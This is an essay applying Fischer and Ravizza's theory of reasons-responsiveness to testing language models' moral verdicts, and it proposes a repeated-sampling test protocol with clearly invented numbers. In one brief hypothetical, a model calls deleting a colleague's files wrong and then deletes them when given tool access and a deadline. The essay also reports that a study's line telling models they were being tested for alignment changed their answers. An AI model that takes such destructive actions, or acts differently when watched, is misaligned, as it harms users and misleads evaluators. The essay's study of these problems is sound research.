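# Patterned receptivity to moral reasons as a test for language models

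## Guidance control, reasons and a language model's verdict

Theories of moral responsibility are about when it is fair to praise or blame someone for what she did. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza presented one of the most influential in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. On their account, a responsible person can recognize reasons for acting, some of them moral, and can act on at least some of the reasons she recognizes. If a large language model answers a thousand moral questions, what would show that it meets the first requirement and recognizes moral reasons?

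A high score would not settle whether a language model responds to moral reasons. Asked whether it is wrong to steal a coat from a shop, a model may answer "yes" because the shopkeeper's loss counts against the theft, or because "stealing" and "wrong" so often appear together in the text it learned from. Related questions give better evidence, such as whether taking the coat is still wrong if it already belongs to the person taking it, or if the shop is on fire and the owner has begged passers-by to save the stock.

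Fischer and Ravizza's account suits this problem because it tests for recognition of reasons across many cases. But they developed it for people. *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza 1998) mentions machines only as a contrast, in a question about whether people without open alternatives would still differ from "mere brutes or fancy machines". Applying the account to a language model extends it beyond its original purpose, and some parts apply better than others.

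### Guidance control

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two examples to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. In the first, a driver turns her car right and could have turned it left. In the second, she turns right in exactly the same manner, but the steering has a fault she doesn't know about, and the car would have gone right even if she had tried to steer it in another direction. She has regulative control, the power to make the car go somewhere else, only in the first example. She has guidance control in both, because the car goes right as a result of her steering. She would lack it if a sneeze or a seizure had jerked the wheel. Fischer holds that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

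By the definition in Todd and Tognazzini's *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008), an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the way an action comes about, rather than a particular part of the brain. Ordinary practical reasoning is one mechanism, and stimulation by a neurosurgeon's electrode is another, even where the resulting movement looks the same.

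The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates why guidance control is assessed by the mechanism behind an action, even though the person is the one held responsible. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he feels like it. A demon, whom the entry names Jerry Garcia, wants him to keep playing and will take over his mind at the first sign that he means to stop. The sign never comes, so the demon never does anything. If Jimi Hendrix had asked Zappa to play the guitar instead, Zappa would normally have agreed, but the demon would have stepped in and kept him playing the banjo. As a whole person in his actual surroundings, Zappa cannot respond to Hendrix's request, yet he is plainly playing of his own accord. His usual way of making decisions can respond to the request, because without the demon it would lead him to put the banjo down.

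Fischer holds fixed the mechanism that actually produced the action and asks what the agent would do through it if the reasons were different. The imagined cases are evidence about the real one. Zappa would have stopped for Hendrix, which suggests that he was already responding to reasons when he played.

The procedure's weakness is that someone has to judge when two cases involve the same mechanism, and Fischer simply assumes that people have intuitions about the clear cases. The supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* objects that this leaves him and Ravizza with no principled way of telling mechanisms apart. It prefers the approach of the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, who specifies that he holds fixed the desire that leads to the action, the motives behind that desire and the agent's scheme of values. With people, intuition may be good enough most of the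 time. It is less reliable with a program whose instructions an operator can rewrite between questions, so an experimenter will have to state what she is keeping constant.

### Seeing a reason and acting on it

A sufficient reason here is a consideration strong enough in the circumstances to justify acting otherwise. For example, a man in a shop badly wants to pocket a razor. He could resist the urge, and he knows that stealing is wrong, but he pockets it anyway. The wrongness of theft is a sufficient reason to leave the razor on the shelf, and he sees that reason but does not act on it. (The shoplifter comes from *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on autism and Fischer and Ravizza's theory; the razor is added here.)

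Fischer and Ravizza distinguish receptivity, the capacity to recognize the reasons there are, from reactivity, the capacity to choose and act on the reasons one recognizes. The man with the razor recognized the reason against stealing but didn't act on it, so his failure was one of reactivity. A second shoplifter, who sincerely cannot see that the shopkeeper's loss counts for anything, fails in receptivity.

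Strong responsiveness, the most demanding standard of responsiveness to reasons, is too strict a condition for moral responsibility. It requires that, in every case where the same mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognizes that reason, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice. The first shoplifter fails this test by stealing, so the standard absurdly implies that he is not responsible for the theft. It has the same implication for everyone who knowingly does wrong.

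Weak responsiveness also holds the mechanism fixed, but requires only that there be *some* possible case in which the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognizes it, and does otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza used this as a first approximation, then gave it up as too weak. Imagine a shoplifter who would hold back only if a sulky teenager were reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door, which he would take as a reason not to steal. He passes the test because he responds in that one case, yet few people would say that he has the control that responsibility requires. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

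Fischer and Ravizza's own position, moderate responsiveness, lies in between. It sets a stricter standard for recognizing reasons than for reacting to them. In Todd and Tognazzini's statement of the view, the mechanism must be "regularly" receptive to reasons, some of which are moral, but need only be weakly reactive. Weak reactivity means that in at least one possible case the agent recognizes a sufficient reason to do otherwise, moral or not, and does otherwise for that reason. The man with the razor is reactive enough if he would have put it back on noticing a guard.

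This is a low bar, and critics have attacked it. Fischer and Ravizza defend it by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele answered with the example of Fred, an agoraphobe who has not left his house in ten years and misses his own daughter's wedding. Fred would leave if the house were on fire, because he fears fire even more than the street. He can therefore react to a reason to leave, so the theory implies that he is responsible for staying at home. Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept this result in *Replies*. They argue that Fred's urge is strong but resistible, unlike that of a person with an electrode in his brain, and that someone can be responsible without being blameworthy. They would not be inclined to blame Fred. This may not satisfy readers who feel that Fred could not help staying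 at home, and Fischer later wrote that he could drop the "all of a piece" claim, if necessary, and keep his main conclusions.

The dispute over Fred does little to undermine a test of recognition, because Fred presumably recognizes that a daughter's wedding is a reason to go out. If he lacks anything, it is the power to act on that reason.

So far, the receptivity half of the middle position has only two limits. Responsibility takes recognizing more than one sufficient reason, but not every one. Between those limits, Fischer and Ravizza want a pattern that another person could understand, so the requirement depends on what makes a pattern understandable. The theory also doesn't list the reasons there are. Fischer counts this as a strength, because he thinks a theory of responsibility would be worse if it depended on one particular view of what reasons are, or of which considerations count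 as reasons. A person writing test questions for a model can't stay neutral in the way a philosopher can, because they have to decide whether a shopkeeper's loss is a reason, and how it compares with a child's hunger.

Responsibility also requires more than receptivity. The mechanism must be the agent's own, and Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, says she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. On his account, she typically does this by coming to believe, during her moral education, that her choices affect the world and that she is a fair target for other people's moral reactions to what she does. An agent who lacked those beliefs could recognize every moral reason and still lack guidance control. Besides control, responsibility has a condition about what the agent knows, which Todd and Tognazzini mention and set aside.

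### What a model's verdict is

When a person says that a theft was wrong, we usually assume she is reporting a view she holds. When a language model outputs the same sentence, it is safer to start with how the model produced it.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, given all the text so far. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The model's verdict is produced in the same way, so the same scenario can end in "wrong" on one run and "permissible" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the verdict is mostly the same on every run, but repeated runs don't show how close the other answer was.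 It is better to record the verdict probability, which is the share of repeated samples in which the model gives a certain verdict on the scenario.

Several things shape these probabilities before anyone asks about a coat:

- Pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. A great deal of that text is people arguing about right and wrong.
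- Post-training, in which they adjust the weights further, with example answers, human or automated ratings and sometimes written principles, so that the model answers questions in the manner they want. Moral answers are among the things they rate.
- The system prompt, a text that the operator of a service places ahead of the user's question. "You are a cautious legal assistant" and "You are a blunt friend" can lead to different verdicts from the same weights.

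The fourth influence arises during the answer itself. Many current models write out reasoning before they give a verdict, and every sentence of it becomes part of the text from which the next token follows. If *s* is the scenario, *r* a piece of written reasoning and *v* a verdict, then

P(v | s) = Σ P(r | s) × P(v | s, r),

where the sum runs over all the pieces of reasoning the model might write. Some invented numbers show what this does. A father takes a coat from a shop for his child on a freezing night. In 70 percent of runs the reasoning turns on the shopkeeper's loss, and the verdict is then "wrong" 98 percent of the time. In the other 30 percent it turns on the child, and the verdict is "wrong" only 40 percent of the time. Overall the model answers "wrong" in about 81 percent of runs (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.806). Somebody who asked once and heard "wrong" would have no idea that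 the answer depended so heavily on which consideration came up first.

On the most natural reading, the mechanism in Fischer's sense includes the model's weights, its system prompt and whether it answers with or without written reasoning. The weights alone are not enough, because the same weights under a different system prompt may produce a different verdict by what looks like a different route. This reading is a judgment call of the kind Fischer leaves to intuition.

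In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) tries to describe the same machinery as an agent, using a definition by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They define an agent as having states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. A model's weights and passing internal activity would be the representations, the user's prompt and the fine-tuning would supply the motivation, and generating text would be the acting. Dai thinks the fit is superficial where responsibility is concerned, because List and Pettit also require control over the choice between options, and a system might represent complex moral judgments without having that control. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this is closer to a doubt about reactivity than about receptivity. Dai allows that present or future systems may represent such judgments, and this is the part of the argument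 that a thousand verdicts could help test.

Questions about moral reasons test little beyond whether a model recognizes those reasons. A model can say that deleting a colleague's files without asking is wrong, then delete them when a user connects it to a file system and gives it a deadline. This would be the same problem as with the man with the razor, and no number of questions about files would have revealed it.

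In the invented example, the model's answer is drawn at random and comes out "permissible" about one time in five, so in a sense the model could have answered otherwise. But Fischer asks how adding an alternative that is "entirely arbitrary or accidental" from the agent's point of view could give the agent control that was missing before. A randomly drawn token is such an alternative, so it does not make the model freer. Nor does it show that the model failed to register the reason against theft on that run. A better test is whether the one-in-five rate changes when the reasons do, for example whether it falls when the night is mild and the father means to sell the coat.

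## What Fischer and Ravizza require of the pattern

The shoplifter who would hold back only if a teenager were reading *Ham on Rye* next door recognizes just one, absurd reason not to steal. An obvious fix is to require the agent to recognize more reasons, whether two, ten or a hundred.

Adding more reasons does not solve the problem, as an example in Michael McKenna's *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2005) shows. Edward has no toes, and Edwina would help him only if he were wearing a Yankees cap. In an expanded version, she would also help him if he had just been singing a Beatles song or if he smelled of garlic. She now has three reasons instead of one, but Edward's condition still doesn't matter to her, and McKenna calls the longer list just as perverse as the cap alone. He credits the point to Fischer and Ravizza. The solution has to lie in how the reasons relate to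 one another and to the situation.

Fischer and Ravizza's solution is regular receptivity. In Todd and Tognazzini's formal statement, a mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. There are possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognizes the reason.
2. Those scenarios make up an understandable pattern of recognition.

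The requirement that the pattern be "understandable" causes most of the difficulty. The agent must see some order among reasons. The pattern must make sense to an outsider who knows what the agent values and believes, and it must have some basis in reality. Moderate responsiveness, the wider condition that includes regular receptivity, also requires some of the reasons to be moral. An agent can meet any one of these requirements while failing another, so it helps to consider them separately.

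### Order among reasons

In a passage quoted in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, Fischer and Ravizza want an agent who "recognizes how reasons fit together, sees why one reason is stronger than another", and understands that if one reason is sufficient, a stronger one must be sufficient too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a supplement to its entry on compatibilism, illustrates the idea with a woman called Matilda, who is waltzing at a dance and enjoying herself immensely. She would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000, which seems sensible. Suppose, however, that she would keep waltzing if offered $1,001, or any other sum except exactly $1,000. Then whatever makes her stop at $1,000 can't be an appreciation of what the money would do for her, because $1,001 would do at least as much.

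As told, the example concerns what Matilda would do, which mixes reactivity with receptivity. To isolate recognition, we can ask which offers she would count as reason enough to stop, whether or not she then stopped. The erratic Matilda counts $1,000 as enough but $1,001 as too little, while a sensible Matilda counts any offer of $1,000 or more as enough. The sensible Matilda's recognition can be sound even when she fails to act on it. If she heard that her mother had been badly hurt in an accident, she might admit that she ought to go and help but keep waltzing because she was having too much fun.

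This demand excludes most possible patterns of judgment. Suppose Matilda considers ten offers, each larger than the last, and judges each one sufficient or insufficient. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, but only 11 are orderly, because she can switch from "insufficient" to "sufficient" at any of the ten offers or never switch. The demand doesn't limit where she switches, so her answers can be orderly whether she would stop for one cent or hold out for a billion dollars.

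Order also applies across different kinds of reason. According to the encyclopedia, reasons of similar weight should affect Matilda in similar ways. If $1,000 is enough because she is behind on her rent, her landlord's offer to forget $1,000 of the rent should also be enough. Less similar reasons are harder to compare. For example, it isn't obvious whether a friend's disappointment outweighs $1,000. Moral reasons often have no common unit, but some comparisons are still easy. If a language model judges a lie wrong because it will cost a stranger $100, it should not judge the same lie permissible when it will cost the stranger $10,000 and nothing else has changed.

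Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to give consistent answers and also to understand *why* one reason is stronger than another. Someone who had memorized the rule "always prefer the larger number" could answer questions about money consistently without knowing what money is for. We would have to ask her further questions to find out whether she knew.

### The imagined interview

Fischer and Ravizza imagine a third party who questions the agent about actual and hypothetical cases, then judges whether the answers make sense together. The interview doesn't have to take place. As Todd and Tognazzini explain, the agent must be disposed to tell a story that would make her choices understandable, but she doesn't need to have told one.

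Todd and Tognazzini give the example of a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic, which you buy for $50. You would have recognized a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. If you have no explanation for this, they conclude that you are not responsible for buying even the $50 ticket, though $50 may be a perfectly good price. They think the process behind the purchase does not really take account of prices.

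Suppose you explained to the interviewer that the $6 million ticket was for a benefit night whose proceeds would rebuild a children's hospital. The higher price would then come with a strong reason to buy, and your answers would no longer be out of order. Your answers must be ordered by the strength of the reasons, and price is only a rough indication of that strength. By asking questions, the interviewer can find a difference that the list of prices doesn't show.

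The interviewer also considers the agent's preferences, values and beliefs, which Fischer and Ravizza call subjective features. If a man turns down free concert tickets for two Friday evenings but takes one for the Sunday in between, his choices look arbitrary until the interviewer learns that he keeps the Jewish Sabbath. She does not have to keep the Sabbath herself to understand his choices. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) quotes a summary from Fischer and Ravizza's book that describes this third party as someone who "understands the agent's values and beliefs".

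Knowing about the agent also helps the interviewer judge where the agent's answers should switch. Coates and Swenson describe Larry, who has little money to spare. He considers a Super Bowl ticket too expensive if it costs more than $1,000, but not if it costs $600. His answers are orderly, but they are harder to understand than if he had drawn the line at $500, because he can't really afford $600.

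Ordinary conversations sometimes provide the same kind of evidence as the interview. In another of Coates and Swenson's examples, Marcia promises to pick you up from the airport but doesn't come. She apologizes, explains that she has been depressed, and says that she has been failing all her friends lately. Coates and Swenson treat this last remark as evidence of a pattern. Marcia sees that she had reason to keep her promise to you and that the same kind of reason applied to her promises to other people.

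The interviewer knows roughly what people want and believe before she asks them anything, and she can find out the rest. With a language model, it is much less clear which preferences and beliefs she should take into account, or whether the model has any.

### Contact with reality

If the interviewer accepted every belief an agent held, she could make sense of almost anything the agent did. Suppose Edwina believes that only people in Yankees caps can feel pain. Then it makes sense that she ignores Edward when he is bareheaded and helps him when he puts on the cap. Her pattern of helping could even be orderly, with more help going to people she thought were suffering more.

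Fischer and Ravizza require the pattern to be "minimally grounded in reality". McKenna describes their interviewer as idealized, sane and reasonable, and says her judgment is meant to show, by an objective criterion, that the agent is "in tune" with reality. The interviewer must therefore understand the agent's outlook well enough to see how the answers fit together, and must also judge whether that outlook is sane.

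The word "minimally" allows for ordinary mistakes. A woman who leaves a party early because she misread the train timetable acts on a reason that does not exist, but she is still responsible for leaving. If she leaves because she believes the lamps are sending her messages, most people would doubt that she is responsible. Many beliefs fall between these cases, including superstitions and conspiracy theories held by millions of sane people, and "minimally" does not specify which of them are compatible with responsibility.

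It is also unclear whether reality includes moral facts. In their *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza allow that someone might believe in objective moral reasons and require responsiveness to those reasons in particular, but they don't insist on it because their theory is neutral about what reasons are. A moral skeptic and a moral realist could therefore both use the grounding requirement to reject Edwina's belief about caps, because it is a mistake about who feels pain. They might disagree about an agent who has all the nonmoral facts right but gives other people's pain no weight.

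### Moral reasons

Fischer and Ravizza require the pattern of reasons a person recognizes to be orderly, comprehensible and realistic, and to include moral reasons. A shoplifter could meet all of these requirements except the last. She weighs the price of a razor against the size of the fine and her chance of being caught. If the fine doubled, she would see a stronger reason not to steal it. Her beliefs about the cameras are accurate, and an interviewer could follow her thinking. But she never considers the shopkeeper's loss or any other moral reason, so she does not meet Fischer and Ravizza's condition.

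The agent must recognize some moral reasons, but the one reason she must be able to react to need not be moral. The theory therefore gives different answers for different psychopaths. A psychopath who cannot recognize another person's pain as any reason against hurting them lacks guidance control, however cunning he is. One who recognizes that reason but doesn't care can meet the condition, and most people would want to blame him. Psychologists would have to determine which description fits real psychopaths.

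A third psychopath, who is harder to classify, knows which acts other people call wrong and uses this knowledge to predict what they will punish. He could pass an exam on morality. It is doubtful that he recognizes moral reasons, since he cares only about the punishment, but the definition does not specify what recognizing a reason *as* a moral reason involves. It is similarly doubtful whether a language model that uses the word "wrong" recognizes moral reasons.

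Small children present a different problem because they are on their way to meeting the condition. In *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, Agule (2017) attributes their exemption from responsibility to their still-developing capacities to perceive moral reasons and act on them. Coates and Swenson consider the same development in teenagers. In their example, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store, and each would have held back on learning that there were security cameras. They respond equally well to that reason, but Coates and Swenson think that a young teenager typically has a weaker grasp of why moral reasons matter and applies them in a less principled way. They conclude that Alexandra is responsible, though less so than Davis.

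Fischer counts animals among the "sentient creatures who lack free will". In his *Precis of My Way*, he says that people differ deeply from them because people engage in practical reasoning and are morally responsible for what they do. This contrast is broader than the requirement about moral reasons, because it concerns practical reasoning as a whole. A dog may leave the roast alone while its owner is watching and eat it once she has gone. That pattern is regular and easy to understand without supposing that the dog sees anything wrong with theft.

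None of this requires the agent to have moral feelings. Alfred Mele asked Fischer and Ravizza whether an imaginary community of emotionless beings could be responsible if they wanted others to do well and had beliefs about what they morally ought to do. Without objecting that such beings would be blind to moral reasons, Fischer and Ravizza replied by distinguishing two concepts of responsibility. One concerns who is a fit target for attitudes such as resentment, and the other concerns who is a fit subject for judgments of right and wrong. A being without emotions might fit the second concept more easily than the first. Under either concept, Fischer and Ravizza would still require it to see itself as a fit target for the relevant attitudes or judgments.

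### How much regularity is enough

Fischer and Ravizza know that their requirements of "some" moral reasons, a "minimally" comprehensible pattern and a "minimal" grounding in reality are vague. They say in a footnote, which Todd and Tognazzini quote, that regularity need not be absolute, since everyone makes some mistakes, and that how much regularity to require is "a matter of judgment".

This may be good enough for a theory of responsibility. Fischer was once accused, on a different point, of giving no serious argument for his view of which alternative possibilities could matter to responsibility. He answered that philosophers can't argue for everything and must sometimes rely on considered judgments, and he could give the same answer here. People agree about Edwina and about an ordinary shopper who thinks $6 million is too much for a concert. If they disagree about the cases in between,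 that may be because responsibility itself has no sharp boundary.

The reply is less helpful to someone testing a model. If thirty of a model's thousand verdicts are out of order, two careful testers could disagree about whether the model is regularly receptive, and they could not use the theory to settle the disagreement.

Coates and Swenson suggest a way around this by treating receptivity as a matter of degree. In their view, agents differ in the range of reasons they notice. Their wine expert, Tara, chooses bottles by considering tannins and soil, which most people would miss, while Jared, who grew up in a home without much concern for manners, overlooks reasons of etiquette. Agents also differ in how understandably they handle the reasons they do notice, which is where Larry falls short with his Super Bowl ticket.

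This departs from Fischer and Ravizza, who think that an agent is either responsible or not, and that only praise and blame come in degrees. But they also suggested that "profiles" of receptivity and reactivity could help explain how much praise or blame someone deserves, which narrows the gap. For a language model, a profile is more useful than a pass-or-fail result. A single score might not distinguish a model that notices a wide range of moral considerations but weighs them erratically from one that notices very few but weighs them with perfect consistency.

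### What the pattern is evidence of

Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern of recognizing reasons but only one instance of reacting to them. They explain why in a passage that *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* quotes. They say the pattern makes it plausible that the mechanism has the "cognitive power" to recognize the actual incentive to do otherwise. They think a single reaction is enough to make it plausible that the mechanism has the "executive power" to react to that incentive.

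The actual incentive is the one that matters for blame. If a driver goes through a stop sign, we want to know whether she could have seen that sign, but we can't replay the moment, so we might test her eyesight. She may have guessed if she names only one letter on the chart, but if she reads down to the small print, her eyes were almost certainly good enough for the sign. Order and comprehensibility help similarly, because someone who grasps why $1,000 is a reason, and how it compares with other reasons, is unlikely to be guessing.

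An agent can recognize an understandable pattern of reasons and still be unable to recognize one particular reason. Todd and Tognazzini press this objection with the example of Tony, who slaps you across the face to amuse a friend. Tony recognizes Jessica's pain as a reason not to slap Jessica, Brian's pain as a reason not to slap Brian, and so on for everyone except you. No possible change in the circumstances would get his present mechanism to recognize your pain as a reason not to slap you. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognize.

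Fischer and Ravizza's theory can't easily explain how Tony could be responsible for slapping Jessica but not for slapping you. If his pattern is understandable, he meets the condition and is responsible for slapping you. If the gap makes his pattern too odd to understand, he fails the condition whenever he acts on that mechanism, so he isn't responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he sees why he shouldn't.

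Tony's deliberation seems to run the same way in both cases and to miss something in one of them, so it is hard to believe the reply that a different mechanism is at work when he deals with you. If every blind spot counted as a new mechanism, no mechanism would ever have a blind spot. Still, the reply is hard to rule out, because Fischer and Ravizza individuate mechanisms by intuition.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. In one, Fischer and Ravizza would claim that receptivity is "all of a piece", so that anyone who can recognize one reason can recognize any. They already make this claim about reactivity, and Todd and Tognazzini list Derk Pereboom, McKenna and Gary Watson (in his 2001 review *Reasons and Responsibility*) among its critics. The claim is even less believable about recognition, because people seem to have blind spots.

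A more modest claim is that receptivity is "part of a piece" only within a type of reason, so someone who can recognize one reason of a given type can recognize others of that type, but not necessarily reasons of other types. If a friend admitted that he shouldn't have broken his promise to Jim, but said he couldn't see why his promise to Jill was a reason to keep it, we would suspect that he was being stubborn or had lied about Jim. Todd and Tognazzini find this claim appealing, but it does not solve their problem. They can stipulate that Tony is unable to recognize anyone's pain as a reason but can recognize every other type of reason, and he still could not have recognized the only reason he had.

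The modest claim matters a great deal for testing a model, because a tester who asks about promises to Jim can draw conclusions about promises to Jill only if the model recognizes that type of reason consistently. It is strange to suppose that a person would recognize it inconsistently, but the tester would have to check a model by changing names and other details that should make no difference.

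Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add a separate requirement that there be some possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognizes that reason. Tony meets this requirement for Jessica's pain but not for yours, so he is responsible for slapping her but not for slapping you. Fischer seems to have been sympathetic, since Todd and Tognazzini thank him for his encouragement and say he was the first to see a version of the worry.

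Their repair still has the original problem on a smaller scale, because it requires only one scenario in which the agent recognizes the actual reason. A slightly different Tony, who would recognize your pain as a reason if and only if you were wearing a Yankees cap, satisfies it. When you aren't wearing the cap, he is no better placed to see the reason than Edwina was with Edward. A stricter version would require an understandable pattern in how the agent responds to the actual reason as the surrounding circumstances vary. McKenna attributes a similar idea to Ishtiyaque Haji, who suggests changing the agent's background beliefs while assessing the same reason.

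A blind spot does not always seem to excuse the person who has it. Coates and Swenson discuss racists and bigots, some of whom seem unaware that they have moral reasons to treat everyone equally. Such a person resembles Tony, with a whole group of people in your place, yet many would say that he deserves more resentment than the rest of us, not less. One way to reconcile the two cases is that Tony *cannot* recognize your pain as a reason, whereas a bigot may be able to recognize his neighbors' claims but has never made the effort. A record of each man's verdicts would show the same gap, so to tell them apart, one would have to find out whether anything could get him to recognize the reasons he misses.

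## Turning the imagined interview into a test

Fischer and Ravizza's interview is imaginary, and it would be hard to conduct with a person. After a thousand questions, she would be tired and would remember her earlier answers, and the questions themselves might have changed her mind. The interview is possible with a language model because an experimenter can ask the same question fifty times, each time in a new conversation that contains nothing from the others.

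The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the mechanism: one model version, one system prompt, one set of sampling settings, and written reasoning either on or off.
2. Write graded series, in which one reason grows stronger from each scenario to the next, and factorial scenarios, which combine several considerations in every possible way.
3. Write each scenario in several wordings, and vary the order and the labels of the possible answers.
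4. Put each version to the model many times.
5. Turn the answers into verdict probabilities and look for reversals.
6. Build the reasons profile, a record of which considerations change the verdicts, in which direction and by how much.
7. Use the profile to predict verdicts on scenarios that played no part in building it.

### Where the method comes from

Most of these steps are older than language models. Conjoint analysis, which *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) traces back to Luce and Tukey in 1964, measures what people care about by having them judge options that differ in several ways at once. For example, someone choosing between coats that differ in price, color and lining shows how much warmth matters to her without having to put a number on it. Such choices are usually summarized by the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid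 Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) credits to Hainmueller and colleagues in 2014. This is the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one of its features changes, across combinations of all the other features.

Policy capturing applies similar arithmetic to the decisions of experts. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, start from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which treats a judgment as a weighted sum of the cues available to the judge:

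J = β₀ + Σ βᵢCᵢ

Here each C is a cue, such as a patient's symptom, and each β is the weight the expert gives it. Researchers estimate the weights from the expert's decisions, so they don't have to rely on her own account of how she decides. Weller and Barkett coded 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights for 45 yes-or-no features, then estimated one set of weights for the court and another for each of ten language models.

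The Moral Machine was an online experiment that applied conjoint analysis to moral choices. People chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare, while the program randomly varied features such as the characters' age, number and social status. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), 2.3 million people made 39.61 million choices. On average, people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones.

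Researchers soon used the method on language models. *MoCa* (2023) estimated average effects using stories from earlier psychology experiments, and acknowledged that this choice might have biased the estimates. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generated 10,000 car dilemmas by varying nine factors. But a contrast between young and old has only two levels, so it can't show whether verdicts keep responding to a reason as it grows stronger.

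The MoralChoice survey is a precedent for measuring a verdict probability by repeated sampling. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 28 models about 687 clear-cut scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, and counted how often each model chose each action. Because the scenarios were separate stories, the survey could show what a model chose and how consistently, but not which detail of a story had affected the choice.

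Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran the closest existing test to the one described here in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs, raised the stakes of each dilemma over five levels, wrote each level in five ways, and sampled each version 100 times.

### Keeping the mechanism fixed

The experimenter should keep more constant than the name of the model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) counts the model version, the exact form of the request and the date of the answer as parts of the system under study. Chupilkin (2026) points out in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* that companies can change a model without announcing it. Chupilkin therefore restricted each request to a single hosting company, prevented the service from switching to another, and stored the model identifier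 returned with every answer.

The same experiment shows how much one line of a prompt can affect a model's answers. Chupilkin asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war and varied five features of the decision. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of them. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", success had the largest effect on only eight, and civilian casualties had the largest effect on the other twelve. If a tester included that sentence in half of her questions, she would mix two patterns, and her combined results might not accurately describe either one.

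A tester should also keep the temperature fixed at the setting people will actually use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to remove noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can replace the noise with a distortion. Suppose a model answers with a single word and approves of an act at a rate of 0.55 in one scenario and 0.45 in the next. At temperature zero those rates become 1 and 0, so a small difference looks like a complete reversal.

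The tester needs to run the whole test separately with and without written reasoning, and again for each system prompt they want to draw conclusions about.

### Writing the scenarios

Graded series are based directly on Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that someone who accepts one reason as sufficient should also accept a stronger one. In one invented series, Nadia has promised to help a friend carry a sofa upstairs at noon. On her way she finds a stranger who has fallen off his bicycle, and she misses the appointment because she stays to help him. Nobody else is around, and her phone is dead. In the first version the stranger has scraped his palms. In the second he has sprained an ankle and can't walk, in the third he has broken a leg, and in the fourth he is bleeding heavily from a deep cut. The model must say whether it was all right for Nadia to break her promise.

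Libert and colleagues restrict each series to a single dimension along which the injury plainly grows, and they hold every other moral feature constant. This is harder than it sounds. In one of their series, a support agent may recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. They point out that a cheap upgrade might help her while an expensive one would harm her, so the recommendation changes from a kindness to an injury partway through the series. A tester who assumed that a higher price simply makes the same wrong worse would misunderstand what her questions vary.

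Factorial scenarios show how considerations combine. Chupilkin set each of five features to "low" or "high", which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible wars, and presented each war to every model ten times with and without the added sentence. Because every combination appears equally often, the effect of civilian casualties can't be confused with the effect of cost. Chupilkin notes, however, that researchers can't use labels like "low" and "high" to measure how a model responds to the number of casualties. A study can combine the two designs, as *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does by pairing each level of a crime's severity with each level of closeness to the person involved.

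A good factorial set also varies a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the color of the stranger's jacket. If changing the color changes the model's verdict on Nadia, the model has a small version of the Yankees cap problem.

The test also has to account for wording. Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario in six forms, made from three question templates and two orders of the possible actions, and averaged over them. Someone has to check that the rewritten versions still describe the same situation. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used a language model to rewrite thousands of everyday dilemmas and had two people audit 100 of the results. Both judged that all 100 kept the original conflict, although 6 percent had another defect, such as a shift in tone.

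The two researchers also ran each original dilemma three times before counting how often rewriting it changed a model's verdict. Otherwise, they would have mistaken some of the model's ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the wording.

### Four invented models

Suppose four models each judge Nadia's broken promise 50 times at every step of the series. The table gives the share of answers that approve of what she did. All the numbers are invented.

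| Model | Scraped palms | Sprained ankle | Broken leg | Heavy bleeding | Largest drop | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 | none | – |
| B | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| D | about 0.97 | about 0.97 | about 0.97 | about 0.97 | 0.02 at most | 0.03 |

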